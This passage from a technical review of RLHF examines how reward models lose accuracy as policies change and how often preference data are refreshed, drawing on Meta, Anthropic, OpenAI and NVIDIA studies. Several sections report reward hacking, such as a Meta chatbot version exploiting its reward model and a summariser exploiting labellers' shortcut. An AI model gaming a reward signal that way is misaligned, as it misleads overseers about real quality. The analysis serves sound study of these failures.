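In a related theoretical result, Kim and colleagues show that developers who know which features matter can design a set of pairs before training that guarantees convergence in two rounds, however poorly the starting policy covers the best policy. Choosing better pairs at the start may therefore provide some of the benefit of a refresh. But developers would need to control which responses the labeller compares, whereas information-directed exploration can choose only among responses that the current policy generates.

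### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need only a million choices to match offline RLHF with a billion, a saving of 1,000 times. This is an extrapolation. They fitted each method's win rate against the SFT model with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of choices, and a and b are constants for each method. The win rate is 50% when n equals a and approaches 100% as n grows. A larger b means a faster approach.

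Setting two such curves equal shows how the saving grows. If the better method has constants a₁ and b₁ and the offline method has a₂ and b₂, then n₁ choices with the better method are worth

n₂ = a₂ · (n₁/a₁)^(b₁/b₂)

choices offline. Going from 20,000 to a million online choices is a 50-fold increase. On the projected curves, the offline equivalent rises from about 200,000 to a billion, or 5,000-fold. That requires b₁ to be about 2.2 times b₂.

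The projection is sensitive to this ratio. If it were 1.8, a million online choices would match about 230 million offline ones. The experiments used at most 200,000 training prompts with one choice each, so the projection assumes that the offline curve holds for a dataset 5,000 times larger than any tested.

The formula also assumes that both methods would approach a 100% win rate with enough choices. If offline RLHF levelled off at 80%, no number of offline choices would match an online policy that wins 85% of the time, and the saving would be infinite. The tenfold saving was measured, but the thousandfold figure depends heavily on the chosen curve, so it is a poor guide to how many labels a developer could save.

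### Why online training collapsed late

Frequent refreshes don't guarantee stable training. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier checkpoint avoided its effects, but both left the policy worse than it could have been.

Their solution was to add a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every training signal. When the policy trains on response Y paired with Y′, the signal is

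P(Y beats Y′) − ½ + ε

where P is the reward model's prediction and ε is the nudge. A positive signal makes Y more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. If the reward model gives Y an 80% chance of winning, the signals without a nudge are +0.3 for Y and −0.3 for Y′. With an illustrative nudge of 0.05, they become +0.35 and −0.25. With it, online training continued to improve at the full learning rate.

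Asghari and colleagues do not explain why this works. When training makes a rejected response less probable, some of the freed probability may go to text the policy has never produced, which may be worse than either response in the comparison. The nudge would counteract this by slightly favouring text the policy already produces.

Stale labels can't have been the main cause of the collapse, whatever the mechanism was, because the reward model received new labels after every batch and ε contains no information about preferences.

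### How often to refresh

Few experiments vary the refresh interval while keeping everything else the same. Wolf and colleagues collected 1,000 comparisons in every round, so more rounds always meant more labels. Asghari and colleagues write that periodic RLHF improves as the interval gets shorter, but they tested only one interval, 400 batches. Online RLHF has a much shorter interval, but it also uses a different training procedure.

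In theory, a fixed budget of labels should not be split into too many batches, because Kim and colleagues' proof holds only if each batch meets a minimum size. If that minimum is 2,000 labels and the budget is 10,000, the guarantee covers at most five rounds. Pooling the batches may relax this limit, because each new reward model then also learns from earlier batches.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closest among 2026 experiments to testing frequency. The policy trained on an ordinary reward model's scores, except that the gold score replaced them for a random share of responses. The policy also received a penalty if the ordinary reward model had overrated one of these responses by more than a set amount. The penalty was larger when checks were rarer, so that check frequency multiplied by penalty size stayed constant.

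| Share of responses checked | Size of the fine (multiple of the excess) | Win rate against the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Across all the frequencies Wang and colleagues tested, the win rate, judged by two separate language models, rose by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in frequency (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). They attribute part of the difference to rare, very large penalties, which are disruptive because a few responses then dominate an update. For a similar reason, developers refreshing a reward model may do better with frequent small corrections.

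But this evidence is indirect, because the checks changed the policy's reward without retraining the reward model. The experiment also held the expected fine constant rather than the number of labels, so checking 20% of responses takes about 61,000 gold judgements over the run, compared with about 6,000 for checking 2%.

Refreshing the data more often does not always improve results, even when labels are free. In *Humanline* (2025), a fixed reward model scored new responses from the current policy. Generating these responses every 32 training steps worked best, while generating them at every step was slower and gave worse results. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no benefit from refreshing labels every 30, 62 or 125 steps, though its labels described the model's own behaviour rather than preferences.

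The speed of human labellers limits how often the model can be updated. Asghari and colleagues collected their first 20,000 choices in about 313 batches, and each batch had to be complete before the next update. If people took a day to return each batch, collecting these choices would take ten months. A developer in that position would probably choose larger batches and accept somewhat less fresh comparisons.

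### What a simulated labeller leaves out

In both main experiments, as in those of Ackermann and colleagues, the same model supplied the labels and judged the final policy. This makes a refresh look as good as possible, because no bias shared by the labellers can remain after it.

The gold model also scores answers the same way throughout the experiment, which favours pooling because old comparisons never become wrong. The random choices in Asghari and colleagues' simulation add noise that depends only on the difference between two scores, whereas a human labeller may also make more mistakes on long or technical answers, or late in the day.

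Choosing the pairs on which a reward model's predictions disagree most may bring in those that people find hardest to judge. The simulated labeller is no more likely to make a mistake on these pairs than on any others with the same difference in score. If people do make more mistakes on them, each chosen comparison would contain less information than in the simulation, and the tenfold saving would shrink.

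Gao and colleagues' warning about shared errors also applies to Asghari and colleagues, who used Google models as both the labeller and the policy's reward model. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues tested a related problem by training policies against reward models from the same family and from different ones. Reward models scored responses from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but were no easier for policies from that family to exploit. This constant bonus would largely cancel out when Asghari and colleagues compare two policies from the same family, but a labeller's bias towards a particular style of answer would remain and would reward that style in every new batch.

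## Human labellers: how well old reward models judge newer models

With human labellers, the closest equivalent to these simulations is to test an old reward model on people's later comparisons of newer responses. Few developers publish such tests. The main example here is *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's March 2026 report on chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

### How Meta collected its comparisons

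Meta built 15 versions of its model between January 2024 and April 2025, the last eight of them after a public launch in July 2024. Each version went through roughly the same cycle:

1. Users and internal testers talk to the current model. Meta samples their conversations, drops near-duplicates and limits any one character to 3% of the sample.
2. Annotators compare pairs of responses and pick the more engaging one. In *static* annotation, they judge the last response in an existing conversation. In *interactive* annotation, they chat with a character themselves and judge two responses at each turn.
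3. Meta adds the new comparisons to all the earlier ones and trains a new reward model on the total.
4. A new policy starts from Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters. It learns from high-scoring responses to recent prompts, then goes through DPO and reinforcement learning.
5. In a one-week trial, randomly chosen users get the new version while others keep the old one.

Meta therefore pooled its comparisons and restarted the policy each time, the combination that worked best in Wolf and colleagues' simulations.

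### Accuracy one batch later

The researchers tested four reward models on four batches of comparisons from late 2024. Each row of the table represents a reward model, identified by the date of the newest batch in its training data. Each cell gives the model's accuracy on static comparisons, then on interactive ones.

| Newest training batch | Tested on Sept. 23 batch | Oct. 18 batch | Nov. 18 batch | Dec. 29 batch |
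|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 23 | 72.5% / 60.8% | 57.2% / 50.3% | 55.8% / 50.0% | 57.5% / 51.3% |
| Oct. 18 | 71.5% / 63.4% | 72.1% / 64.4% | 55.7% / 51.0% | 55.5% / 52.1% |
| Nov. 18 | 73.2% / 64.5% | 74.3% / 62.4% | 72.5% / 62.8% | 61.9% / 54.6% |
| Dec. 29 | 74.2% / 64.4% | 73.5% / 63.1% | 75.4% / 64.8% | 74.2% / 66.9% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so only the margin above 50% is informative. On static comparisons, the September model's margin fell 68%, from 22.5 points on its own batch to 7.2 points on the next batch, dated 25 days later. On interactive comparisons, it fell 97%, from 10.8 points to 0.3.

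After that first drop, the September model's accuracy hardly changed between the October and December batches. If it had lost another 68% of its remaining margin on each new batch, its static accuracy in December would have been 50.7%, not 57.5%. The October model's accuracy also dropped sharply on the next batch and did not decline further on the one after. The smallest one-step loss, from November to December, came over the longest interval, 41 days. A half-life would therefore describe these results poorly.

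Retraining restored accuracy on each new batch. Adding the October comparisons raised static accuracy on the October batch from 57.2% to 72.1%, about what the September model had reached on its own batch. The same addition changed accuracy on the September batch by only one point, so the improvement came from the content of the new comparisons, not their number. Retraining lowered accuracy on earlier batches by at most two points.

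Refreshing a reward model did not reliably help it judge the next batch. The October model, trained on one more batch than the September model, judged the November static comparisons no better (55.7% against 55.8%). The November model did somewhat better on the December batch, at 61.9%. This may mean that reward models generalise better after training on several different batches, but it is a single case.

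### Whether label noise or the test sets explain the drop

Noisy labels lower measured accuracy. Suppose a single annotator's choice contradicts the majority view with probability e, independently of the reward model's errors. Then

measured accuracy − ½ = (accuracy against the majority view − ½) · (1 − 2e)

If e is 22%, a measured 72.5% corresponds to 90% agreement with the majority, and 57.2% corresponds to 63%. The noise shrinks both margins over 50% by the same factor, so the relative loss is still 68%. Noise of this size is plausible, since Meta's reward models scored about ten points higher on pairs where three annotators agreed.

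Noise could explain the drop only if the October labels were much noisier than the September ones. A reward model that still agreed with the majority 90% of the time would score 57.2% only if e, the share of labels that differ from the majority, were 41%. With that much noise, no reward model could score above 59% on the October batch, but the retrained one scored 72.1%.

A similar argument suggests that the loss of accuracy in *CharacterFlywheel* did not come from later pairs being harder to judge. Retraining would not undo a loss of that kind, but it undid the whole loss there. Pairs did get harder to judge in an earlier Meta project. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that as the model improved, annotators rated a growing share of pairs as nearly equal in quality. The reward model for helpfulness was right on 80.7% of pairs with a clear winner and only 54.7% of near ties. If annotators used the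 four ratings equally often, its accuracy would average 66%. If near ties rose to half of the pairs and the other three ratings stayed equally common, the same reward model would average 62%.

Both arguments assume that the researchers kept the test pairs out of training. The researchers do not confirm this for the table, and they do not give the size of the batches or test sets. The accuracies of 72% to 75% on familiar batches are too low for the reward models to have memorised the answers, but a partial overlap is harder to rule out. A long chat produces several comparisons, and if some went into training and others into the test set, a reward model could benefit from having seen the same conversation. That would inflate the accuracies on familiar batches and exaggerate the drop.

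Small test sets are a lesser concern. With only 200 pairs per batch, the standard error of the September model's 15-point drop would be just under five points. The October model's drop was just as large, so chance is unlikely to explain both.

### Whether the policy's drift explains it

Meta released one new version between each batch date and the next: version 10 on September 30, version 11 on October 25 and version 12 on November 25. This timing is consistent with policy changes making the old reward models less accurate, but other things also changed in those weeks.

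Version 10 allowed characters to send images without being asked. Users' topics may have shifted, and Meta chose its samples partly to target known weaknesses. The annotators may also have changed. The researchers write that they kept their guidelines consistent and adjusted them only when necessary, which makes a sudden change in standards less likely, though a gradual one is still possible.

The way Meta produced the pairs is another possible cause. Meta generated some alternative responses with a pool of models and others by prompting a model to rewrite a response in a specified way. If one batch's rewrites usually won, a reward model could learn to favour their style, which would not help it judge the next batch if Meta had changed the rewriting prompts or models. Meta filtered out pairs with large differences in length or number of emojis, but this would not remove subtler traces of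 a rewriting prompt. A change in style between batches would explain both the sudden drop and the lack of further decline.

Training against a reward model can have the same effect. Suppose people dislike preachy answers and the reward model has learned to score them lower. Once the policy stops writing them, two of its responses will rarely differ in preachiness. People will still prefer some responses to others, but for reasons that the reward model has captured less well. The reward model's accuracy then falls as soon as a policy has learned to avoid what it penalises, and stays low for later policies that have learned the same thing. This would be an effect of policy drift, but a different one from the effect of moving steadily away from the original responses.

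The restarts may also matter. Every policy started from Llama 3.1 rather than from the previous version, so version 12 did not necessarily differ more than version 10 did from the models that produced the September batch.

Separating these causes would require the same annotators to compare responses from the old and new versions in the same week, on the same prompts. If the September reward model did well on the old version's responses and badly on the new one's, the cause would be the change in the policy. If it did badly on both, the cause would be the prompts or the annotators. *CharacterFlywheel* has no such test. It also gives no KL divergences, so readers can't tell how many nats of drift the drop corresponds to or place it on Gao and colleagues' curve.

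The table is therefore strong evidence that reward models can become unreliable within a month in a live product. It is much weaker evidence of how much reliability they would lose from policy drift alone, for example in a pipeline that keeps the same prompts and only trains the policy for more rounds.

### How far the scores overstated progress

Before the launch, Meta also measured how often people and the reward model each preferred a new version's responses to the previous version's. On average over versions 2 to 7, people preferred the new version 51.3% of the time, and the reward model preferred it 56.3% of the time. The reward model's rate exceeded 50% by about five times as much as people's did.

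Some of this difference would appear even with a perfect reward model, because noisy human choices pull win rates towards 50%. At the 22% noise rate in the earlier example, a true margin of 6.3 points would shrink to 3.5, but the measured human margin was 1.3. The two tests used different conversations, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the reward model exaggerated the improvement in quality.

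After the launch, Meta relied on its user trials. It measured *engagement breadth* (how regularly users engaged during the week) and *engagement depth* (how much they engaged, if they did at all). The table shows both, next to the share of prompts on which the reward model preferred the new version. Meta calculated that share separately for internal conversations and ordinary users' conversations.

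| Version | Reward model win rate, internal | Reward model win rate, users | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.7% | 52.2% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 59.4% | 53.6% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 65.8% | 63.7% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
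| 15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user conversations, 70.7%, and was the only version to reduce depth (95% interval 0.2% to 5.6%). Meta's researchers concluded that the policy had exploited the reward model, and they limited future win rates to 65%, with 60% as the ideal.

Their own results give this limit little support. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% on user conversations, yet depth rose by 18.2% and 11.2%. Across all eight versions, the correlation between the user win rate and the change in depth is only about 0.1. The gap between the user and internal win rates looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version. On internal conversations, the reward model rated the previous version higher than version 12. But version 12 is the only failure among the eight, so a large gap may not predict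 the next one.

This failure occurred even though the reward model had probably learned from fairly recent comparisons, since Meta released version 12 only a week after the date of the November batch and less than six weeks after the October one. Staleness may not have been the main cause, because the researchers responded partly by no longer optimising directly against models that predict users' reactions. Users might also prefer version 12's responses and still spend less time chatting, and Meta reports no human side-by-side comparison for that version.

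### New prompts without new labels

Meta also compared recent and older prompts by training two policies from the same checkpoint with reinforcement learning. One used prompts from conversations with the latest model, and the other used prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a user trial, the policy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% higher depth and 1.6% higher breadth. The report gives no confidence intervals for these figures.

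A prompt here is the whole conversation before the response, including what the model wrote in earlier turns. Recent prompts therefore put the policy in situations that its latest behaviour creates. They also match what users currently talk about, and the experiment cannot separate these two advantages.

The researchers say the prompts were the only difference between the two policies, so the benefit did not require new human judgements. Developers who refresh a dataset with new comparisons usually collect new prompts too, so some of the improvement that follows may come from the prompts.

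A model can also pick up bad habits from earlier versions through recent prompts. In another experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so it could not reward emojis directly. The policy's average use of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per response over 120 training steps. The researchers concluded that the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the prompts. The reward model may also have favoured an enthusiastic tone that tends to come with emojis. If the researchers are right, new comparisons would not fix the problem unless the developer also cleaned the prompts.

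### Repeated annotation at larger scale

Meta already collected new comparisons regularly before *CharacterFlywheel*. For Llama 2, annotators produced 14 weekly batches. These grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 and totalled about 1.4 million. Meta trained five successive versions of the policy with reinforcement learning or with fine-tuning on the responses that the reward model scored highest.

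*Llama 2*, a common source for the claim that reward models become less accurate as the policy changes, warns that accuracy "can quickly degrade" unless the reward model is trained on responses from the latest policy. It doesn't report a measurement of this effect. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing, enough for a table like the one in *CharacterFlywheel*, but the report gives only combined results. It does show that reward models improved as weekly data accumulated. However, the new comparisons also made the dataset larger, so the improvement doesn't show how much their freshness contributed.

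The Llama 2 researchers checked for overoptimisation by scoring the policies with a second, more general reward model, trained on a range of public datasets, and comparing its scores with those of their main reward models. They found no divergence and suggested that the regular updates might be the reason. However, they had no run without updates to compare with, and the two kinds of reward model may have shared errors because the main ones were also trained partly on public datasets.

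The third version of the policy, trained only on responses from the second, became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data solved this. A policy can therefore lose abilities by training only on recent data, even when its reward model is up to date.

Meta collected new human comparisons in each of six rounds of training Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The reward model was trained on all the comparisons so far, while DPO used only the latest batches. This division suits the two methods because a reward model needs the wider range of responses, whereas DPO gains most from comparisons of responses that the policy might still produce. Annotators also wrote more complex prompts as the model improved, so an old reward model tested on a later round would have faced harder prompts as well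 as newer responses.

Other developers appear to work in a similar way. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers who use RLHF in production keep updating the comparisons and the reward models.

### Comparisons with equal numbers of labels

Two older experiments with human labellers come closer to isolating the value of fresh comparisons, because they held the number of labels fixed.

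In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. For each label, a person picked the best of four summaries. In the offline version, the researchers collected all 60,000 labels on the original model's summaries. In the online version, they spread 60,000 labels over the training run and retrained the reward model 19 times.

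Three people then judged each pair of summaries, for 1,024 documents per task. The majority preferred the online model's summary for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, without explaining the difference.

With 1,024 documents, sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points, but training runs also vary, and each of these models came from a single run. On Reddit posts, an online model with 60,000 labels won only 40% of the time against one with 30,000. More labels should not make a model worse, so chance can apparently shift a result ten points from an even split. The online advantage was 14 to 15 points on both tasks. Its appearance on both makes it more credible, but its size is very uncertain.

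On two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, online labels made almost no difference. With 5,000 labels each, online models won 50% and 52% of comparisons with offline ones. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that such tasks need very little data. Training also kept the policies close to the original model, at a KL divergence of about 10 nats for the cheerful style and 6 for the descriptive one, so a reward model trained on the original model's responses may have remained accurate on the policies' responses.

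The online summarisation model, trained on fresh labels, learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% and 84% of documents, respectively. Copying kept the summaries accurate, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers checked for copied text as a shortcut instead of judging the whole summary. They wrote that the need for quick labels had made this harder to notice. Labellers from the same company judged the final models, so a model that had learned to satisfy their shortcut would also do well in the evaluation.

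Ziegler and colleagues recommended that later work collect labels in batches, freezing the reward model while the policy trains on each batch. Slower collection leaves time to check the labellers. They also found that ratings from 1 to 10 drifted during training as labellers adjusted to the policy's outputs. Comparing two responses avoids any drift that affects both equally.

The other experiment is in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings. The reward model for one learned from about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the initial model. The reward model for the other learned from the same number of comparisons, divided equally among three sources:

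- responses from the initial model
- responses that an early reward model had selected from several candidates, usually 16
- responses from policies that Bai and colleagues updated about once a week over five weeks

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. Both datasets were the same size, so the advantage did not come from having more labels.

The improvement may not have come entirely from newer responses either. Bai and colleagues note that the pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and that their work probably improved, so the later labels may have been better. Each policy also trained on prompts from its own set of comparisons, along with prompts written by a model. The policy with newer labels therefore had newer prompts too, and the test of recent prompts in *CharacterFlywheel* suggests this can matter. Two thirds of the mixture came from improved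 responses, but only one third came from policies trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment cannot show how much the weekly updates added beyond selecting better responses.

Bai and colleagues also report the accuracy of their final reward model on each source: 74% on the initial model's responses, 70% on the selected ones and 67% on those from the updated policies. This model had trained on all three sources, so the lower figures mean that people's choices between better responses were harder to predict even with fresh labels. The drop therefore measures something different from the steeper decline at Meta.

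During reinforcement learning, the reward model's scores predicted a much larger improvement than crowdworkers' choices showed. A significant part of this gap disappeared when the reward model scored the conversations that crowdworkers had judged, instead of a fixed set of test prompts. Counting only which response the reward model preferred, not by how much, made little further difference. The remaining gap could therefore reflect real disagreement about which responses were better, although noise in the crowdworkers' choices would also make their margins smaller than the reward model's.

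## Training reports: long synthetic runs from small human datasets

Meta's old reward models lost much of their accuracy within a month, but some developers have trained policies for several rounds without new human labels and reported steady improvement. In one of the longest such runs, also at Meta, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) used a method called ALMA (Alignment with Minimal Annotation) to train an eight-billion-parameter model for ten rounds from 9,000 labelled examples.

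### Ten rounds from 9,000 examples

The run began with the pretrained Llama 3 8B and two small datasets. One contained 5,000 example answers from the open collection Daring-Anteater. The paper counts these as human-labelled but doesn't explain who wrote them. For the other dataset, people scored two responses to each of 2,000 prompts, from 0 ("unusable") to 10 ("outstanding"). These 4,000 scores are the only human judgements of model responses in the pipeline.

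1. The researchers trained the pretrained model on the 4,000 scores to make a judge, which plays the role of the reward model.
2. They trained the pretrained model on the 5,000 answers to make the SFT model.
3. In each round, they generated 200 responses to each of 50,000 new prompts and kept the response that the judge scored highest.
4. They then trained the pretrained model again, on the 5,000 answers and all the responses selected so far.

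Over ten rounds, the judge scored about 100 million responses, or 25,000 for every human score. The final training set had 505,000 examples, so the human share was at most 1%. The whole run took about five days on 512 GPUs.

Two other models, GPT-4o and the open reward model Armo, graded the results. The table shows their average scores over five sets of test prompts.

| Model | Armo score | GPT-4o score |
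|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, pretrained only | 3.95 | 4.00 |
| After training on the 5,000 answers | 7.78 | 7.94 |
| After ten synthetic rounds | 8.34 | 8.22 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8.41 | 8.25 |

Llama 3 8B Instruct is Meta's chat version of the same model, trained with millions of human annotations. By both measures, the ten rounds closed about 90% of the gap between the SFT model and the Instruct model, but that gap was small. On the Armo score, 87% of the total improvement over the pretrained model came from fine-tuning on the 5,000 answers, before the judge had labelled anything.

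The score rose by 0.42 in the first five rounds and by 0.14 in the last five. Yasunaga and colleagues write that the benefit of adding rounds starts to slow after ten. They tested this with a fixed computing budget, so runs with more rounds had fewer responses per prompt. The result therefore concerns how best to divide that budget, and doesn't show that the model had learned all it could from the human data. The growing training set may also explain some of the slowing. The newest responses made up 91% of it in the first round and 10% in the tenth, so each new batch had less effect.

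### How ALMA limits drift

The judge did not change during the ten rounds, so its errors could have compounded through repeated selection. Several design choices work against this.

Yasunaga and colleagues started each round again from the pretrained model because the latest model may have overfitted or forgotten things. Improvements carry over through the accumulated responses, as in the Qwen computer-use model described earlier. The researchers give no separate result for the restarts, so it is unclear how much these helped.

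The responses also come from a mixture of models, with one third from the latest model and the rest from two SFT models trained on the same 5,000 answers with different random seeds. By the best-of-n formula, picking the best of 200 responses moves the output distribution 4.3 nats of KL divergence away from the pool. These shifts could add up if the whole pool came from the latest model, because each round would start where the previous one ended. In every round, though, two thirds of the pool comes from the SFT models, which have never trained on a synthetic label.

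The researchers tested the mixture in the second synthetic round, using MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts in eight categories.

| Source of the 200 responses | Average score | Science and engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model and two SFT models | 7.55 | 8.32 |
| Latest model only | 7.53 | 8.26 |
| Two SFT models only | 7.51 | 8.30 |
| One SFT model only | 7.48 | 8.27 |

When the researchers sampled only the latest model, they saw more invented facts and worse results in some categories, including science and engineering. They think the SFT models stay more accurate because those models learned from correct seed answers. The numbers alone are weak evidence, since a difference of 0.06 on about ten prompts could easily be chance. The test also came too early to show how errors build up. A ten-round run that sampled only the latest model would have been the best test of whether the mixture prevents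 drift, but the paper doesn't report one.

New prompts also help, because a model that has already learned the selected answer to a prompt tends to repeat it, which leaves the judge little to choose from. Yasunaga and colleagues therefore had the pretrained model write 100 million prompts, grouped them into a million clusters and, in each round, took one unused prompt from each of 50,000 clusters. Models trained on these prompts scored 7.89, compared with 7.79 for models trained on randomly chosen prompts. As in Meta's chatbot project, better prompts helped without any new human judgements.

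The choice of training method made less difference. DPO raised the score faster at first, to 7.99 after one round, compared with 7.89 for imitating the best responses. Both methods reached 8.07 after three rounds, and imitation was slightly ahead after five, with 8.20 compared with 8.16.

### Why 4,000 scores were enough for a judge

The 4,000 scores amount to at most 2,000 comparisons. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, reward models trained on so little data barely beat chance. ALMA's judge did much better on RewardBench, a public test in which a judge picks the better of two responses.

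| Judge | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model with three examples in the prompt | 49.2% | 60.1% | 37.2% | 62.7% | 44.7% |
| Trained on the 4,000 scores, whole-number output | 66.9% | 77.7% | 35.7% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| The same judge, averaged output | 84.6% | 93.3% | 55.0% | 87.0% | 88.9% |
| After further training on its own scores | 86.3% | 92.2% | 53.7% | 87.0% | 92.4% |

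The largest improvement required no additional labels. A judge that outputs only whole numbers gives many responses the same score, so Yasunaga and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. If the judge gives an 80% probability to 9 and 20% to 10, the response scores 9.2. This raised accuracy by almost 18 points, so the judge had already learned distinctions that were lost in its whole-number scores.

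ALMA concludes that pretrained models already know enough to be aligned with little human data. In terms of the information inequality discussed earlier, most of what the judge knew about good answers came from pretraining, and the human scores mainly taught it how to apply that knowledge. If so, ALMA's success doesn't show that 4,000 scores generally contain enough information for ten rounds. A small dataset would probably do worse if people's preferences were unusual or specific to one product, because pretraining text would contain less about them.

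In the last row of the table, the judge scored 20,000 synthetic responses and then trained on its own scores. Its accuracy rose by 3.5 points on reasoning and fell by 1.3 points on hard chat comparisons. The fall is small and may be due to chance, but it fits the idea that training on a model's own labels can make its existing knowledge easier to use without correcting its predictions of what people like.

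A more serious weakness is that the judge's accuracy on hard chat comparisons was close to chance both before and after this step. The judge could still be useful in early rounds, because 200 responses from a weak model include some obviously bad ones. As the policy improves, more of the choices are between good responses, where the judge may do no better than chance. This could also have contributed to the slowing. The paper doesn't report the judge's accuracy on responses from later rounds, which would show whether the human signal was fading.

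### Judges that keep changing

ALMA builds on a method in which the judge changes every round. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained one model both to answer prompts and to score its own answers. They argued that a frozen reward model limits how far a policy can improve.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" started with Llama 2 70B and two sets of examples drawn from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations: 3,200 answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. A model wrote the scores and reasons in the second set, and the researchers kept only those whose order agreed with human rankings. The first version of the model trained on both sets. It then wrote four answers to each new prompt, scored them, and trained with DPO on the best and worst. The paper reports three iterations, but the first used only the seed data, so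 there were two synthetic rounds, with 3,964 and 6,942 pairs.

Without new human labels, the model became better at judging a fixed set of human-written answers from Open Assistant. Its agreement with held-out human rankings of these answers rose from 78.7% to 80.4% after one round and 81.7% after two. This shows that the model didn't forget how to judge those answers, but not how well it judged its own responses, which changed a lot over the two rounds as their average length rose from 1,092 to 2,552 characters.

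Other abilities declined over the two rounds. Accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on grade-school maths problems and from 35.5% to 31.9% on a set of factual questions. Each round continued from the previous round's model, so some of this decline may be the forgetting that ALMA's restarts are meant to prevent. Yuan and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and expect the improvement to level off. They did not evaluate safety or determine whether the model had begun to exploit its own scoring.

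Later versions of the method also use no new human comparisons. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the original method does not focus on improving the judge, which can stop improving and lead to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the judge's errors. A successor called Meta-Rewarding therefore also trains the model's judging, using rewards for its evaluations. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies the loop to step-by-step reasoning. After initial supervised training, each version of the model trains on preferences that the previous version produced. These methods may teach a model to judge more consistently, but they cannot detect when people disagree with its judgments.

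### What ALMA's evaluators could miss

GPT-4o and Armo were not used to select ALMA's training responses, so the higher scores can't simply be the judge's own errors. But they are still language models, and may score some of the same traits highly as the judge does, such as a confident tone. A shared preference for longer answers is common too, but probably doesn't explain the result, because on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for length, ALMA's final model won 22.8% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, and Llama 3 8B Instruct won 22.9%.

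Yasunaga and colleagues also used the Armo score to choose between designs during development, so the final system's Armo score may be somewhat inflated. The GPT-4o score rose by 0.28, half the Armo score's gain of 0.56, though the two scales may not be comparable. Using Armo to choose designs also brought a little outside information about preferences into the pipeline.

The evaluation mainly covered helpfulness and accuracy. Yasunaga and colleagues leave a deeper study of safety to future work and don't claim to match Llama 3 8B Instruct on every kind of task. The comparison with millions of annotations is a little unfair to the Instruct model, since some of those annotations presumably trained it for things these tests don't measure.

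### Nemotron-4 340B: 98% synthetic data

NVIDIA used a small human dataset for a much larger model, with 340 billion parameters. Over 98% of the model's post-training data were synthetic (*Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, 2024). Despite its name, the model isn't part of the Nemotron 4 family that NVIDIA previewed in December 2026 (Faisal, *Nvidia Unveils Nemotron 4, Its Next Open AI Models*, 2026).

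NVIDIA used about 20,000 human-annotated examples. It used half for supervised fine-tuning and the other half, a dataset called HelpSteer2, for reward model training and preference training. Unlike a Bradley–Terry model, this reward model predicts five separate ratings (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) and combines them into one score. NVIDIA found that this design helped the reward model distinguish helpful answers from ones that were merely long.

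NVIDIA used the reward model to filter out weak synthetic conversations before supervised fine-tuning, to rank responses for synthetic comparisons, and to select preferred responses that were good enough to imitate. For early versions of the data, NVIDIA had ranked responses with a general language model. It switched because that model was right on only 54% of RewardBench's hard chat comparisons, compared with 87% for the reward model. ALMA's judge, at 53.7%, was about as accurate as the general language model.

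Training had six stages. The last three used a method called reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO).

| Stage | Training examples | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Following instructions | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, code only | 800,000 | 6.79 | 46.4% | 77.6% |
| Supervised, general | 200,000 | 7.99 | 61.4% | 87.9% |
| DPO | 160,000 | 7.90 | 61.7% | 88.5% |
| RPO, first round | 300,000 | 8.21 | 78.2% | 91.1% |
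| RPO, second round | 300,000 | 8.31 | 79.9% | 91.8% |
| RPO, third round | 300,000 | 8.22 | 79.9% | 92.3% |

DPO uses only the order of two responses, and it keeps pushing them apart even if one is just slightly better. RPO also uses the size of the difference. It trains the policy until

β · [ log( π(A|x) / π₀(A|x) ) − log( π(B|x) / π₀(B|x) ) ] ≈ r(x, A) − r(x, B)

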